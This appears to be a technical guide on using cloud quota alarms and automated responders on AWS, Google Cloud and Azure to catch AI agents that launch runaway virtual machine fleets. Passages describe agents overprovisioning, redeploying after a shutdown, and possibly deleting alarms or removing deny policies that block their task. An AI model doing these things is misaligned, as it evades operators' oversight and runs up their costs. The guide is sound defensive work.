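Azure counts a virtual machine toward quota usage until someone deletes it, even if it has been deallocated. Deallocating a machine releases its hardware and ends the charges for compute, though not for the disks. If someone instead shuts the machine down from inside its operating system, Azure keeps the hardware reserved and continues to charge for it.

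A quota alarm can stay on after someone has dealt with the problem. Suppose an agent raises regional usage from 60% to 90%, and an administrator deallocates all its machines. Their compute charges stop, but the machines still count against the quota, so usage remains at 90%. The administrator has to check each machine's state to confirm that the response worked.

The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose a subscription has 50 deallocated machines from an old project. They already count toward the quota, so if an agent starts all 50, compute charges resume but quota usage stays the same. No quota alarm would detect this, whatever its threshold. Deleting unneeded machines removes the risk and makes quota usage a better measure of what is running.

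Unlike AWS, which doesn't count stopped machines, Azure still counts a deallocated machine against the quota. This helps during an incident because a runaway agent can't use that machine's share of the quota to launch another. The agent could still restart the old machine if it has permission.

### The three providers compared

The table covers ordinary virtual machines and the alarms described so far.

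| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit counted | vCPUs | vCPUs, GPUs and machines, under separate quotas | vCPUs and machines, under separate quotas |
| Scope | Account and region, by class of machine | Project and region, by machine family or GPU model, plus some global quotas | Subscription and region, as a total and by machine family |
| Counts stopped machines? | No | Only toward the quota on the number of machines | Yes, until someone deletes them |
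| Update interval | 1 minute | 1 minute according to Google Cloud, 5 to 15 minutes according to Coop | Alert rule runs every 5 to 15 minutes |
| Documented delay | No separate figure | No figure for consumer quotas, up to 150 seconds for newer GPU models | No figure, but the index can be out of date |
| GPU coverage | In vCPUs, under the G and P classes | In GPUs, by model | In vCPUs, under the GPU families |

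## When a quota alarm fires: threshold, growth rate and delay

How much warning a quota alarm gives depends on its threshold, how fast usage grows, and the delay between a launch and the message that reports it. If an agent adds one machine an hour, the alarm can fire long before the account reaches its quota, but at thirty machines a minute the quota may be full before the alarm fires.

### From launch to notification

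On AWS, the delay starts when a new machine enters the running state and is added to the vCPU count. The new count then has to reach CloudWatch. AWS publishes this metric every minute, and *Cloud Metric Delay*, from Datadog, whose monitoring software collects these metrics, puts the reporting delay for such metrics at about two minutes. CloudWatch compares the count with the threshold once a minute, according to AWS's *Alarm evaluation*. Many alarms need more than one high reading, which takes extra minutes, and then a message still has to reach someone.

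AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation*, an article on AWS's question-and-answer site, traces an alarm that fires only when three one-minute periods are all above the threshold:

| Time | What happens | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | The metric jumps above the threshold | Off |
| 10:01 | The first minute's reading has not arrived | Off |
| 10:02 | The reading for 10:00–10:01 arrives | Off |
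| 10:03 | The reading for 10:01–10:02 arrives | Off |
| 10:04 | The reading for 10:02–10:03 arrives | On |

The alarm fires about four minutes after the jump. CloudWatch has its first high reading after about two minutes, and the second and third, which the alarm also needs, arrive over the next two. The jump in this example comes exactly on the minute, so a real delay could be somewhat shorter or longer.

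A new metric can take longer to appear in CloudWatch, up to 15 minutes according to AWS re:Post's *How do I troubleshoot inconsistent CloudWatch metric values*. This could delay an alarm that fires when GPU usage rises above zero, because the account may have no GPU usage metric until the agent launches its first GPU machine.

On Google Cloud, most metrics take about 60 seconds to become visible, and the alarm's own calculations can take up to five and a half minutes more. An alarm could therefore take six and a half minutes even with no retest window, and longer if the data arrive as irregularly as Coop found. On Azure, most of the delay probably comes from the alert rule, which is scheduled to check only once every 5 to 15 minutes.

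Notifications usually add little delay, but delivery can fail. Google Cloud warns that email and SMS messages sometimes take minutes, and that SMS and Slack messages may not arrive at all, so an operator should use at least two channels. AWS's slower Automatic Management notices are a useful backup if nobody reads the alarm's single message, because AWS repeats them every six hours while utilization is at or above 95%, and every 24 hours below that. The operator has to enable them in advance, though, because monitoring can take a day to begin.

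Sending the data through outside software adds more delay. Datadog collects most CloudWatch metrics every 10 minutes by default, for a total delay of 10 to 12 minutes. A streaming option cuts this to two or three minutes. It is simpler to run the quota alarm in CloudWatch and send only the alert to other tools.

### One high reading or several

CloudWatch lets the operator choose how many recent readings to check and how many of them must be above the threshold for the alarm to fire. If usage jumps at 10:00 and stays high, a one-of-one alarm fires at about 10:02, a two-of-three alarm at 10:03 and a three-of-three alarm at 10:04.

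AWS re:Post recommends two of three as the default for most alarms, because a single high reading is often a passing spike. That suits a metric such as processor load, which jumps around from minute to minute. The vCPU count is much steadier because a running machine stays in the count until it stops, so a high reading almost always means the machines exist. A second reading a minute later won't show whether anyone intended to start them. One of one therefore seems the better choice for catching a runaway agent, unless the account often runs machines for only a minute or two.

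The alarm's period should stay at one minute. A longer period would delay any alarm that uses the average instead of the Maximum statistic, since a jump in usage can take several minutes to raise the average above the threshold. CloudWatch also has alarms that run every 10 seconds, but they need a metric recorded that often, and AWS collects usage metrics only once a minute.

Readings sometimes arrive after CloudWatch has evaluated the alarm. The graph then changes to include them, so it can show usage above the threshold at a time when the alarm stayed off. The alarm's History tab keeps the values CloudWatch evaluated, so an operator can find out there why an alarm fired late.

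### Calculating the warning time

Warning time is the time between usage crossing the alarm threshold and usage reaching the quota. Let Q be the quota in vCPUs, θ the threshold as a fraction of the quota, and r the growth in vCPUs per minute. The alarm threshold is θQ, which leaves (1 − θ)Q vCPUs before the quota is full. At r vCPUs a minute, filling that space takes:

warning time = (1 − θ)Q ÷ r

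With a quota of 1,000 vCPUs and an alarm threshold of 80%, 200 vCPUs remain when usage reaches the threshold. The table shows how long they last if an agent launches 8-vCPU machines, and how many vCPUs are in use when the alarm fires.

| Growth per minute | Warning time | In use after a 2-minute delay | In use after a 4-minute delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 vCPUs (1 machine) | 25 minutes | 816 | 832 |
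| 48 vCPUs (6 machines) | 4 minutes 10 seconds | 896 | 992 |
| 240 vCPUs (30 machines) | 50 seconds | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If usage grows by 48 vCPUs a minute, an alarm with a four-minute delay fires 10 seconds before the quota is full, which is too late for a person to act. At 240 vCPUs a minute, the alarm fires more than three minutes after the quota is full.

An alarm gives notice before usage reaches the limit only if the warning time is longer than the delay. In this example, growth must be below 100 vCPUs a minute for a two-minute delay, below 50 for a four-minute delay, and below about 31 for Google Cloud's delay of six and a half minutes.

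The operator can also lower the threshold, which has to be below 1 − rD/Q for a delay of D minutes. For growth of 240 vCPUs a minute and a four-minute delay, the limit is 4% of the quota, or 40 vCPUs, which ordinary work might well exceed. With a two-minute delay, any threshold below 52% will do. When an agent provisions quickly, requiring three high readings instead of one can therefore leave no usable threshold.

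AWS limits how fast customers can launch machines, but the limit is too high to help here. *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* describes it as a bucket of tokens, with each machine launched using one token. In AWS's figures for its China regions, the bucket holds 1,000 tokens and refills at two a second. An agent with a full bucket could launch 125 machines with 8 vCPUs each in one burst, filling an unused 1,000-vCPU quota before CloudWatch receives a reading. After emptying the bucket, it could still launch 120 machines a minute if the quota allowed.

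### When the quota fills before the alarm fires

An alarm that fires after the quota is full is still useful, because AWS continues to bill for the machines. Suppose the account in the example normally uses 100 vCPUs, and the agent adds 240 a minute until it reaches 1,000. With a four-minute delay, the alarm fires about seven minutes after the agent starts. By then, the extra machines have used about 76 vCPU-hours. If nobody notices for a day, as can happen with a billing alert, they will use about 21,600.

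Responding a few minutes after the account reaches its quota therefore makes little difference to the bill. The delay matters more for other work in the account, because AWS will also refuse the launches a website needs to handle a rise in traffic. Warning time is therefore important to an operator who runs an agent and a production service in the same account. If the agent has its own account, the operator can mostly concentrate on how soon someone stops the machines.

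### Runaways that stay below the threshold

A percentage alarm can also fail by never firing. Suppose an account normally uses 60 vCPUs and has a quota of 1,000, and an agent adds 700 and then stops. Usage levels off at 76%, so an alarm set at 80% never fires, even though the extra machines waste 16,800 vCPU-hours a day.

Slow growth causes a similar problem. If the agent adds one 8-vCPU machine an hour, usage takes almost four days to pass 800 vCPUs. The formula then gives a warning time of 25 hours, but when the alarm fires the agent has already wasted about 34,000 vCPU-hours, far more than the fast agent did in a day. The warning time covers only the period between the alarm and the limit, so it leaves out this waste. For an operator worried about cost, the time from the first unwanted machine to the alarm matters more, and a high threshold makes it longer.

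### Setting the quota close to normal use

A percentage alarm works well if the quota is only a little larger than the agent needs. Suppose the agent's tasks never take more than 60 vCPUs. With a quota of 80, an 80% alarm fires when usage passes 64, so almost any machine added beyond the normal maximum will trigger it. With a quota of 1,000, the same alarm is nearly useless for detecting a fault because it fires only when usage passes 800.

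The small quota leaves very little warning time. Only 16 vCPUs separate the threshold from the limit, and an agent launching one 8-vCPU machine a minute would use them up in two minutes. But this quota also keeps the agent from exceeding its needs by more than 20 vCPUs, so the possible overrun is much smaller.

Operators may find it hard to get a small quota on AWS because the console accepts only increases (AWS, *Requesting a quota increase*). To lower a quota, a customer has to open a support case and name the exact limit and region, according to an answer on AWS re:Post. It may be easier to give the agent a new account, since AWS sometimes sets quotas below the default for new or little-used accounts. AWS can raise quotas automatically, so someone should still check the account's quotas from time to time.

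A tight quota can also block launches the agent has good reason to make, and AWS can take a couple of days to approve an increase. For an agent with unpredictable needs, a larger quota with an alarm at a fixed number of vCPUs is more practical.

### Counts, growth rates and anomaly detection

An alarm on a fixed count ignores the quota altogether. In the account that normally uses 60 vCPUs, an alarm at 70 catches both the agent that stops at 760 and the one that adds a machine every hour. It also fires whenever legitimate work goes above 70. Three ordinary activities can do this:

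- Autoscaling adds machines as traffic rises and removes them later. It might take the account from 60 to 90 vCPUs over an hour.
- A batch job processes a lot of data in one go. It might start 20 machines with 8 vCPUs each every night, which brings usage to 220.
- A deployment replaces one version of a service with another. If it starts all the new machines before removing the old ones, usage briefly doubles to 120.

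A two-of-three rule wouldn't prevent these false alarms, because all three activities last longer than a few minutes. Giving the agent its own account removes the website's autoscaling and deployments from the count, so of the three, only the agent's own batch jobs remain.

An alarm on the rate of change fires when usage rises too quickly, whatever the total. CloudWatch's DIFF function calculates the change from one reading to the next, so an operator can set an alarm for a rise of more than 40 vCPUs in a minute. If an agent starts from 60 vCPUs and adds 48 a minute, this alarm fires about 15 minutes earlier than one set at 80% of a 1,000-vCPU quota. Gradual autoscaling doesn't trigger it. But it can't distinguish a runaway agent from a nightly batch job or a deployment, and it never fires for an agent that adds one machine an hour.

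Rate alarms also need a one-of-one rule. If an agent launches a hundred machines with one call and they all start within the same minute, the count rises once and then stays level, so DIFF gives one high value followed by zeros. A two-of-three alarm never fires on that pattern. A one-of-one alarm does, but it clears about a minute later while all the machines are still running, so a cleared alarm doesn't mean the problem is over.

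According to AWS, CloudWatch anomaly detection trains a model on up to two weeks of past readings, including hourly, daily and weekly patterns, and uses it to calculate a band of expected values. The alarm fires when usage leaves the band. After enough training, the band should account for the nightly batch job and the usual daytime traffic, but it can't account for one-time events, such as a deployment at an unusual hour.

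The method suits an established account better than a new one. AWS says that a new model can take up to three hours to show the band and up to two weeks to train. An agent's new account has no usage history for training the model, and the agent's normal usage may be irregular anyway.

The model also adapts to sudden changes, but according to AWS re:Post, the band can take several hours to move to the new level and can cause false alarms until then. This adaptation could also hide a real runaway. If nobody responds for several hours, the band may move up to include the agent's extra machines, and the alarm will clear. Slow growth may never leave the band, because the model also follows trends. After an incident, the operator should exclude that period from the training data, which AWS allows, so that it does not become part of the model's baseline.

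In 2026, Google Cloud introduced alarms that compare current readings with up to two years of history. SecurityBrief Asia, a technology news site, reports that the alarms use PromQL and that customers may need separate rules for different kinds of anomaly. A longer history helps with yearly peaks, which a two-week model can't learn, but it helps little with an agent that started work last month.

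| Threshold | Runaway it can miss | Typical false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage of quota | One that levels off below the threshold | Autoscaling in an account with a tight quota |
| Fixed count | One smaller than the margin above normal use | Planned growth, batch jobs and deployments |
| Rate of change | Slow, steady growth | The start of a batch job or deployment |
| Anomaly detection | Gradual growth that the model learns | One-time jobs, and the hours after a permanent change |

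An alarm set at a fixed count is the best starting point because it catches both fast and slow runaways and doesn't depend on the quota or on past data. A rate alarm is a useful addition in an account where sudden growth is rare.

For batch jobs at known times, CloudWatch has mute rules that turn off an alarm's actions during a set period. A runaway that began in that period would go unreported until the period ended, so the operator also needs a higher alarm that is never muted. In the example, the batch job brings usage to 220 vCPUs, so an alarm at 230 could stay active all night. Operators can also use another alarm to suppress the first, but CloudWatch then has to wait for the suppressing alarm to switch on. AWS recommends allowing at least 60 seconds for this, which adds up to a minute to the delay.

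### When usage data stop arriving

A CloudWatch alarm has three states. OK means the metric is within the threshold, ALARM means it is outside, and INSUFFICIENT_DATA means CloudWatch doesn't have enough readings to tell. The operator chooses how an alarm should treat missing readings, and AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* describes four settings. If all recent readings are missing, they have these effects:

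| Setting | If the alarm was on | If the alarm was off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| missing (the default) | INSUFFICIENT_DATA | INSUFFICIENT_DATA |
| ignore | Stays on | Stays off |
| breaching | Stays on | Turns on |
| notBreaching | Clears | Stays off |

For a quota alarm, notBreaching is the worst choice for missing data, because an alarm triggered by runaway provisioning would clear as soon as the data stopped. With the breaching setting, an account that runs no machines between tasks could have its alarm on most of the time, because it has no usage data during those gaps.

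The default is a good choice if the operator also sets CloudWatch to send a message when the alarm enters INSUFFICIENT_DATA. Someone then knows the alarm has stopped working and can check the account by hand. In an account that is often empty, these messages would arrive after almost every task. Keeping one small machine running should prevent that, since there would always be a vCPU count to report.

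The default also works well when a three-of-three alarm has received only one reading, a high one. Once that reading is three minutes old, CloudWatch turns the alarm on without waiting for two more. With `ignore`, the alarm would keep its current state, and with `notBreaching` it would be in the OK state.

Such a gap can last for hours. AWS's notice, *Intermittent missing or delayed EC2 instance and status check metrics* (2026), describes errors in publishing EC2 data in us-east-1 (Northern Virginia) from 7:00 a.m. to 12:05 p.m. Pacific time on February 25, 2026. Some alarms went into the INSUFFICIENT_DATA state. Within 20 minutes, AWS traced the fault to the system that sends EC2 metrics to CloudWatch, but it didn't post its first public update until 10:14 a.m., more than three hours after the errors began.

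The EC2 API worked throughout, so an agent could have kept launching machines. The notice mentions instance metrics and status checks but not the vCPU counts that quota alarms use, so it is unclear whether those alarms failed too. If they did, an agent adding one 8-vCPU machine a minute could have added 2,440 vCPUs before the data returned, provided the quota was large enough. A small program that counts machines through the EC2 API every few minutes would still have worked.

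A similar gap occurred in AWS's Tokyo region on November 11, 2026. For about three hours, EC2 health data were missing or late and alarms went into INSUFFICIENT_DATA, according to AWS's *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026). Many launches also failed, mostly in one group of data centers. Those failures would have slowed a runaway agent, but AWS advised customers to retry failed requests, and an agent that retries too often could create more machines than it needs once the service recovers.

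During the February outage, AWS also warned that missing data could set off customers' automated actions. It recommends that alarms that stop or delete machines based on EC2 metrics act only in the ALARM state. In the INSUFFICIENT_DATA state, sending a message to a person is safer because the machines may be working as intended.

Google Cloud offers a similar choice of how to treat missing data, but only for alarms with a retest window, which makes them slightly slower. By default, an alarm that is already on stays on when data stop arriving, and Google Cloud closes it after about seven days.

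Operators can also cause gaps. CloudWatch has an optional warm-up period after someone creates or changes an alarm, and AWS's *Alarm warm-up periods* explains that the alarm takes no action during that time. An operator who sets a long warm-up and then adjusts the threshold during an incident will stop the alarm from acting until the warm-up ends.

The FILL function, which replaces missing readings with a chosen value, can keep an alarm from ever firing. The newest vCPU reading normally arrives late, so FILL(m1, 0) may put a zero in its place every minute, and a one-of-one alarm would then compare only that zero with the threshold. Launching a test machine that brings usage above the threshold is the surest way to find such a mistake, and it also shows how long after launch the message arrives.

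## What an alarm can shut down automatically

An alarm can start a program as well as send a message, and that program can do almost anything an administrator could do through the provider's API. It can block an agent's launches within minutes, at any hour. The difficult parts are acting in the right order and leaving unrelated machines alone.

### From alarm to action

CloudWatch can stop or terminate a machine without any extra software, but only when the alarm is on a metric for that one machine, according to AWS's *Acting on alarm changes*. A quota alarm tracks the total for a region, so it doesn't identify a machine to stop. The operator has to supply a responder, a small program that finds the right machines and calls the API. On AWS it usually runs in Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand. An alarm can reach it in three ways:

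- CloudWatch calls the Lambda function directly.
- CloudWatch sends the alarm to an SNS topic, which can pass it to the function and to people at the same time.
- CloudWatch reports the change of state to EventBridge, AWS's service for routing events, and a rule there calls the function.

Each message includes the account and region, so one responder can serve many accounts. A mute rule blocks an alarm's direct calls and SNS messages, but CloudWatch still sends the alarm's events to EventBridge. If an operator mutes an alarm for a nightly batch job, a responder connected through EventBridge could still shut down the job.

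If CloudWatch can't reach Lambda, it keeps trying. It isn't guaranteed to retry if the function doesn't exist or if CloudWatch lacks permission to call it. A customer on AWS re:Post whose function never ran traced the problem to the missing permission.

CloudWatch also acts only when an alarm changes state, and AWS's *Alarm actions* explains that it doesn't repeat the action while the alarm stays on. If the responder stops half the machines and the alarm doesn't clear, CloudWatch won't call it again, so the responder has to check whether the shutdown worked.

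Google Cloud alarms send messages through notification channels. Google Cloud's *Create and manage notification channels* recommends only Pub/Sub (Google Cloud's messaging service) and webhooks (which send the alert to a web address) for automation, because the message format of the other channels may change. A webhook's address has to be open to the public internet, so Pub/Sub is the better choice for a private responder.

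On Azure, an alarm triggers an action group, which is a saved list of people to notify and programs to run. The programs can include an Azure function or a runbook (a stored script), according to Microsoft's *Use action groups and alert processing rules to send notifications*.

| Step | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | CloudWatch alarm | Cloud Monitoring alerting policy | Quota alert rule |
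| Message | Direct call, SNS or EventBridge | Pub/Sub or webhook | Action group |
| Responder | Lambda function | Cloud Run function | Azure function or runbook |
| API call | Stop instances | Stop instances | Deallocate virtual machines |

Google Cloud's *Control resource usage with notifications* includes sample code that stops every running machine in one zone and leaves stored files alone. A budget notification triggers it, but the part that stops the machines would work equally well after a quota alarm. An operator who copies it has to extend it to other zones, or an agent's machines there will keep running.

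### Six responses, from mildest to most severe

| Response | What it stops | What keeps costing money | What may be lost | How to reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notify a person | Nothing | Everything | Nothing | No need |
| Pause the agent's process | The agent's next actions | All its machines | Little, though network connections may time out | Resume the process |
| Revoke its credentials | API calls made with those credentials | All its machines | Unsaved work of anyone sharing them | Issue new credentials |
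| Deny new launches | Most new machines | Machines that already exist | Nothing, but legitimate launches fail | Remove the policy |
| Stop its machines | Charges for computing | Disks and reserved addresses | Memory and temporary disks | Start the machines again |
| Terminate its machines | Charges for computing and for deleted disks | Disks that survive and reserved addresses | Everything on the deleted disks | Rebuild from backups |

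Pausing the agent's process is the gentlest way to interrupt it and preserves its working state, which may help the operator find out what went wrong. But pausing doesn't cancel requests the agent has already made. If the agent has just given CloudFormation a template for 50 machines, AWS will go on creating them. And if the agent runs on someone's laptop, a responder in the cloud may be unable to pause it.

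Revoking credentials works wherever the agent runs. An agent on AWS often gets temporary credentials by assuming a role, a set of permissions that several users or programs can share. These credentials last an hour by default and up to 12 hours (AWS), so waiting for them to expire could be expensive. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, revoking a role's sessions blocks every action by anyone who assumed the role before the cutoff, including people who might lose unsaved work.

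Revocation doesn't affect anyone who assumes the role again more than about 30 seconds later, so an agent whose software renews its credentials automatically can keep working. It also doesn't affect long-term access keys, which someone has to deactivate separately.

A deny policy on launches lasts until someone removes it. It is also narrower, because the agent can still read data, finish its current work and delete its own machines. The policy should block starting stopped machines as well as launching new ones, or the agent could restart machines that the responder stops.

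The operator can attach the policy to the agent's role or to the whole account. AWS's account-wide version is the service control policy, which a company applies from its management account to its other accounts. Such a policy restricts every user and role in the account, even administrators, according to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*. It doesn't restrict the management account, so an agent should never run there. It also doesn't restrict service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf.

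Stopping machines is the mildest response that reduces the bill. AWS ends compute charges as soon as a machine begins to stop. The machine keeps its ordinary disks but loses the data in its memory and on any temporary disks on the host computer. It may also get a new public address when it restarts, which can break connections from other systems. Hibernation saves the memory to disk first, but AWS charges for the machine until the save finishes.

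Google Cloud normally gives a stopping machine up to 120 seconds to shut down cleanly, or 30 seconds if it is a Spot machine. It can also suspend a machine, which preserves its memory for up to 60 days. Machines with GPUs can't be suspended, and according to Google Cloud's *Suspend, stop, or reset Compute Engine instances*, machines with TPUs, Google's own AI chips, can't even be stopped. Deletion may be the only way to end the charges from a runaway agent using TPUs. On Azure, the responder has to deallocate machines to end the charges.

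Terminating a machine saves little more than stopping it, because a stopped machine's remaining charges are mostly for disks. Termination may not end those charges either, because AWS keeps some data disks. By default, AWS keeps data disks attached at launch if the user launched the machine from the AWS console, and deletes them if the user launched it from the command line (AWS's *How instance termination works*). Agents often use the command line, so an operator who is used to the console could lose data by terminating an agent's machines.

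Google Cloud customers can disable billing for a whole project. This stops every service in the project, and Google Cloud eventually deletes the resources. Disabling billing also disables the responder if the responder is in the same project, according to Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications*.

### Why launches have to be blocked first

Suppose an AWS account has filled its quota of 100 vCPUs, and the agent retries a refused launch every ten seconds. A responder stops five of its 8-vCPU machines. This frees 40 vCPUs, and the agent's next five attempts succeed. Within a minute the account is running 100 vCPUs again, and its owner is also paying for the disks of the five stopped machines. If usage recovers before the alarm clears, CloudWatch won't call the responder again.

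An agent may be especially likely to do this, because machines that suddenly stop look to it like a failed deployment, and deploying again is an obvious fix. The agent in the DN42 incident kept reapplying its template even though nobody was stopping its machines.

AWS's own software can cause the same problem. An Auto Scaling group keeps a chosen number of machines running. AWS warns that if a budget action stops a machine in such a group, Auto Scaling restarts it or launches a replacement. AWS advises adding a second action that removes permissions from the role used by the group's launch configuration, which contains the settings for creating machines. A responder triggered by a quota alarm stops machines in the same way, so it needs a similar second step.

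Revoking the agent's launch permission probably won't be enough to stop new launches. According to AWS's *Launch template support*, Auto Scaling checks a user's permission to launch machines when the user creates or updates a group, then launches the machines with its own service-linked role. Customers can't edit that role's permissions (AWS's *Service-linked roles for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling*), and service control policies don't restrict it. If an agent has created a group of 50 machines, Auto Scaling can therefore keep replacing them after the operator revokes the agent's credentials and denies launches across the account.

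A more reliable solution is to act on the group itself. AWS's *Suspend and resume Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling processes* describes how to turn off individual parts of a group's behavior. The responder should suspend these three before it stops any machines:

- Launch adds machines to the group.
- HealthCheck marks machines as unhealthy, including any that someone has stopped.
- ReplaceUnhealthy terminates unhealthy machines and creates new ones.

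Suspending ReplaceUnhealthy also protects data, because the group could otherwise terminate the machines the responder had stopped, making the shutdown irreversible. Suspending HealthCheck keeps the group from marking the machines as unhealthy and then replacing them when the operator resumes the other processes. To undo the shutdown, the operator should start the machines before resuming the processes.

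### A responder in outline

This pseudocode is for AWS. It blocks launches, stops the agent's machines and then checks the result:

```
when the quota alarm turns on:

    # Block launches
    deny the agent's role permission to launch or start machines
        and to create, change or resume Auto Scaling groups
    for each of the agent's Auto Scaling groups, in every region:
        suspend Launch, HealthCheck and ReplaceUnhealthy
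    wait 1 minute

    # Find and stop the agent's machines
    repeat up to 5 times:
        machines = all running or starting machines, in every region
        if the account is shared:
            keep only machines with the tag "owner = agent"
        if there are none left: leave the loop
        record their IDs, tags and disks
        stop each machine
        wait 1 minute

    # Check the result
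    usage = vCPUs of all running machines, counted through the EC2 API
    if usage is back to normal:
        send the operator the list of stopped machines
    otherwise:
        phone the person on duty
```

The first wait gives the deny policy time to take effect across AWS, which can take several seconds. The loop catches machines that the agent launched just before the policy took effect. AWS may reject a request to stop a machine that is still starting, so the responder tries again a minute later.

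The alarm covers only one region, but the responder searches every region because an agent that is out of control in one may have launched machines in others. If the alarm turns out to be false, the operator can use the recorded list to see what to restart.

The final check counts machines through the EC2 API because the CloudWatch metric would take about two more minutes to show the drop. On Azure, the responder should check each machine's power state, since deallocated machines still count toward the quota.

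AWS can terminate but not stop a machine whose main disk is temporary storage on the host computer, or a Spot machine from a one-time request. The responder should leave these machines running and report them, unless the operator has given it permission in advance to terminate them.

### Identifying the agent's machines

The usage metric doesn't show what launched the machines it counts. Suppose a website normally uses 60 vCPUs and an agent in the same account normally uses 20. If the total jumps to 140, the extra 60 could come from the agent or from a surge in visitors. If it came from visitors, an automatic response that stops everything in the account would take down the website at its busiest time.

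Tags, the labels customers attach to cloud resources, let a responder choose which machines to stop. But an agent can omit them or write them differently each time. The operator can prevent this with a rule that blocks any launch without the right tag. Machines in an Auto Scaling group can also lack a tag that the group has, because the tag is copied to them only if the group's settings enable it.

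The API logs show who launched a machine even if it has no tag. For machines in an Auto Scaling group, they show Auto Scaling's service-linked role instead of the agent's role. AWS lets customers create a version of the service-linked role with its own name, so an operator could require one for the agent's groups and use that name to recognize their launches in the logs.

Most of this work is unnecessary if the agent has an account, project or subscription to itself. Every machine there belongs to the agent, whether or not it is tagged. A deny policy also affects nobody else, which is why InfoQ recommends a separate account for each agent.

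A dedicated account doesn't help if the agent's own machines run something important. An agent that operates a company's website might have its own account, but stopping its machines would still take down the site.

### The case against automatic shutdown

An automatic shutdown can do more damage than the overspending it prevents. If a false alarm stopped a large online store's servers, the store could lose as much in minutes as the DN42 agent cost its operator in a day. Google Cloud warns in its sample code for disabling billing that the code could stop all services and cause outages. AWS strongly recommends testing service control policies on a few accounts at a time, because the policies can lock people out of services they need.

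This is a good reason not to stop every machine in a shared account automatically, but a much weaker reason not to block the agent's launches. A deny policy on the agent's role has no direct effect on a website in the same account. Even a policy on the whole account should let the website's existing Auto Scaling groups add machines, because it doesn't restrict their service-linked role. The exception that can keep a runaway group running therefore also protects ordinary services. A false alarm mainly prevents staff from launching new machines themselves until someone removes the policy.

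Staged thresholds reduce the risk further. AWS offers a package called Budget Controls for AWS that sends an email when spending reaches 80% of a budget and takes action at 90%. Quota alarms could work the same way. For an account that normally uses 60 vCPUs, they might send a message at 70, block new launches at 100 and stop machines at 150.

These stages give no extra time if the agent launches a hundred machines with one call, because usage crosses all three thresholds at once. A delay between actions works better in that case. The responder can deny launches immediately and stop the machines 15 minutes later unless someone cancels. In the earlier example of 900 unwanted vCPUs, the delay would waste 225 vCPU-hours, compared with 21,600 if the machines ran for a day.

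Termination can usually wait for a person's approval. AWS Budgets can hold an action until someone approves it, as AWS's *Configuring budget actions* describes, and a responder can do the same by sending someone an approval link. Once the machines have stopped, waiting until morning costs little beyond the charge for their disks.

Stopping an agent's machines automatically is worth the risk if the agent has its own account and runs nothing that customers depend on, since a false alarm would only interrupt the agent's own work. If the agent shares an account or runs a live service, it is safer to automatically block it from launching more machines and let a person decide whether to stop the ones already running.

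### Keeping the responder out of the agent's reach

An agent with broad permissions could disable its own safeguards, by accident or because they were blocking its task. It could delete the alarm, raise its threshold, turn off its actions or remove the deny policy from the agent's own role. The responder therefore belongs with the alarm in the monitoring account, which the agent's credentials can't reach.

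The agent's account still has to contain the link that sends metrics to the monitoring account and the role that the responder uses to stop machines. The agent's account can delete the link, but a service control policy can forbid changes to both the link and the role, and can keep the agent from editing its own permissions. The service control policy has to exempt the responder's role so that the responder can add the deny policy to the agent's role.

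The responder is a risk because it can stop machines in every account it covers. It should have permission to stop machines and block launches but not to create anything. If termination needs a person's approval, a separate role should hold the permission to terminate machines.

### Testing with a harmless launch

The operator can test the whole system with one small machine, at a time when the agent is idle:

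1. Run the responder in a simulation mode that only records what it would do. Google Cloud's Python sample for disabling billing has such a mode, and it is on by default.
2. Force the alarm on with the AWS command set-alarm-state. This shows whether the alarm reaches the responder, without launching anything.
3. Turn off simulation and temporarily set the alarm's threshold to the account's current usage. Launch one of the smallest machines with the agent's own credentials and usual tags. The alarm should fire, and the responder should stop the machine.
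4. Request another launch with the agent's credentials, using the API's "dry run" option, which checks permission without creating a machine. AWS should refuse.
5. Undo the shutdown, then repeat the test with a machine in an Auto Scaling group. Make sure the group doesn't replace or terminate it.
6. Undo everything again and restore the threshold.

The operator should write down how long each step took, from the launch to the machine's shutdown, because CloudWatch keeps an alarm's history for only 30 days. The operator should also repeat the test whenever someone changes the agent's permissions, since a new permission might let the agent launch machines in a way the deny policy doesn't cover.

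## Billing alerts and spending caps compared with quota alarms

A billing alert can also reveal a runaway fleet, but usually hours after a quota alarm would. In 2026, Google Cloud and AWS introduced spending caps, which stop usage instead of only reporting it. Google's caps don't cover ordinary virtual machines, and AWS offers its caps to a limited number of customers, so most operators still need a faster warning about runaway virtual machines.

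### Why cost data arrive late

The provider can count vCPUs from a list of running machines, but calculating their cost takes three more steps. It first meters usage, collecting records of how long each machine ran, how much data each disk held and so on. It then prices each record, using rates that differ by machine type and region. Finally, it adds up the records for the whole account and applies discounts, refunds and taxes. Some discounts depend on what else the customer ran, so the provider can't always calculate the cost of one machine from that machine's usage alone.

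AWS says budget notifications can be late because there is a delay between using a resource and being billed for it. It warns that costs may pass the threshold and keep rising before the notification goes out.

AWS updates AWS Budgets, its tool for billing alerts, up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update. However, its list of best practices promises only that AWS updates the underlying billing data at least once a day. A charge that just misses one update therefore usually appears 8 to 12 hours later, but sometimes takes a full day. AWS also needs time to turn usage into a charge before that, so the total delay can be longer.

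Actual costs on Google Cloud typically appear within a day but can take more than 24 hours, according to Google's *Manage spend cap budgets*. Ordinary budgets track these costs, so their alerts can be just as late.

Other billing tools have similar delays. As of 2025, Azure's cost data usually took 8 to 24 hours to appear, and Azure checked budgets against that data once a day. AWS Cost Anomaly Detection, which looks for unusual spending without needing a budget, ran about three times a day on data up to 24 hours old. CloudWatch has a metric for an account's estimated charges, but AWS updated it only several times a day, so an alarm on it is far slower than a quota alarm, even though the two look much alike in the console.

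AWS Budgets can also track usage instead of cost, and AWS suggests using a usage budget to stay within a service's limits. Usage doesn't have to be priced first, but usage budgets update on the same schedule as cost budgets, so their alerts are still delayed. They also add up usage over a period, such as machine-hours in a month, so they don't show how many machines are running now.

### What the delay costs

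Suppose an agent starts a fleet that costs $300 an hour, or $5 a minute. The bill depends on when someone or something stops it:

| Fleet stops after | Cost | How this could happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | $50 | A quota alarm fires within a few minutes and a program responds |
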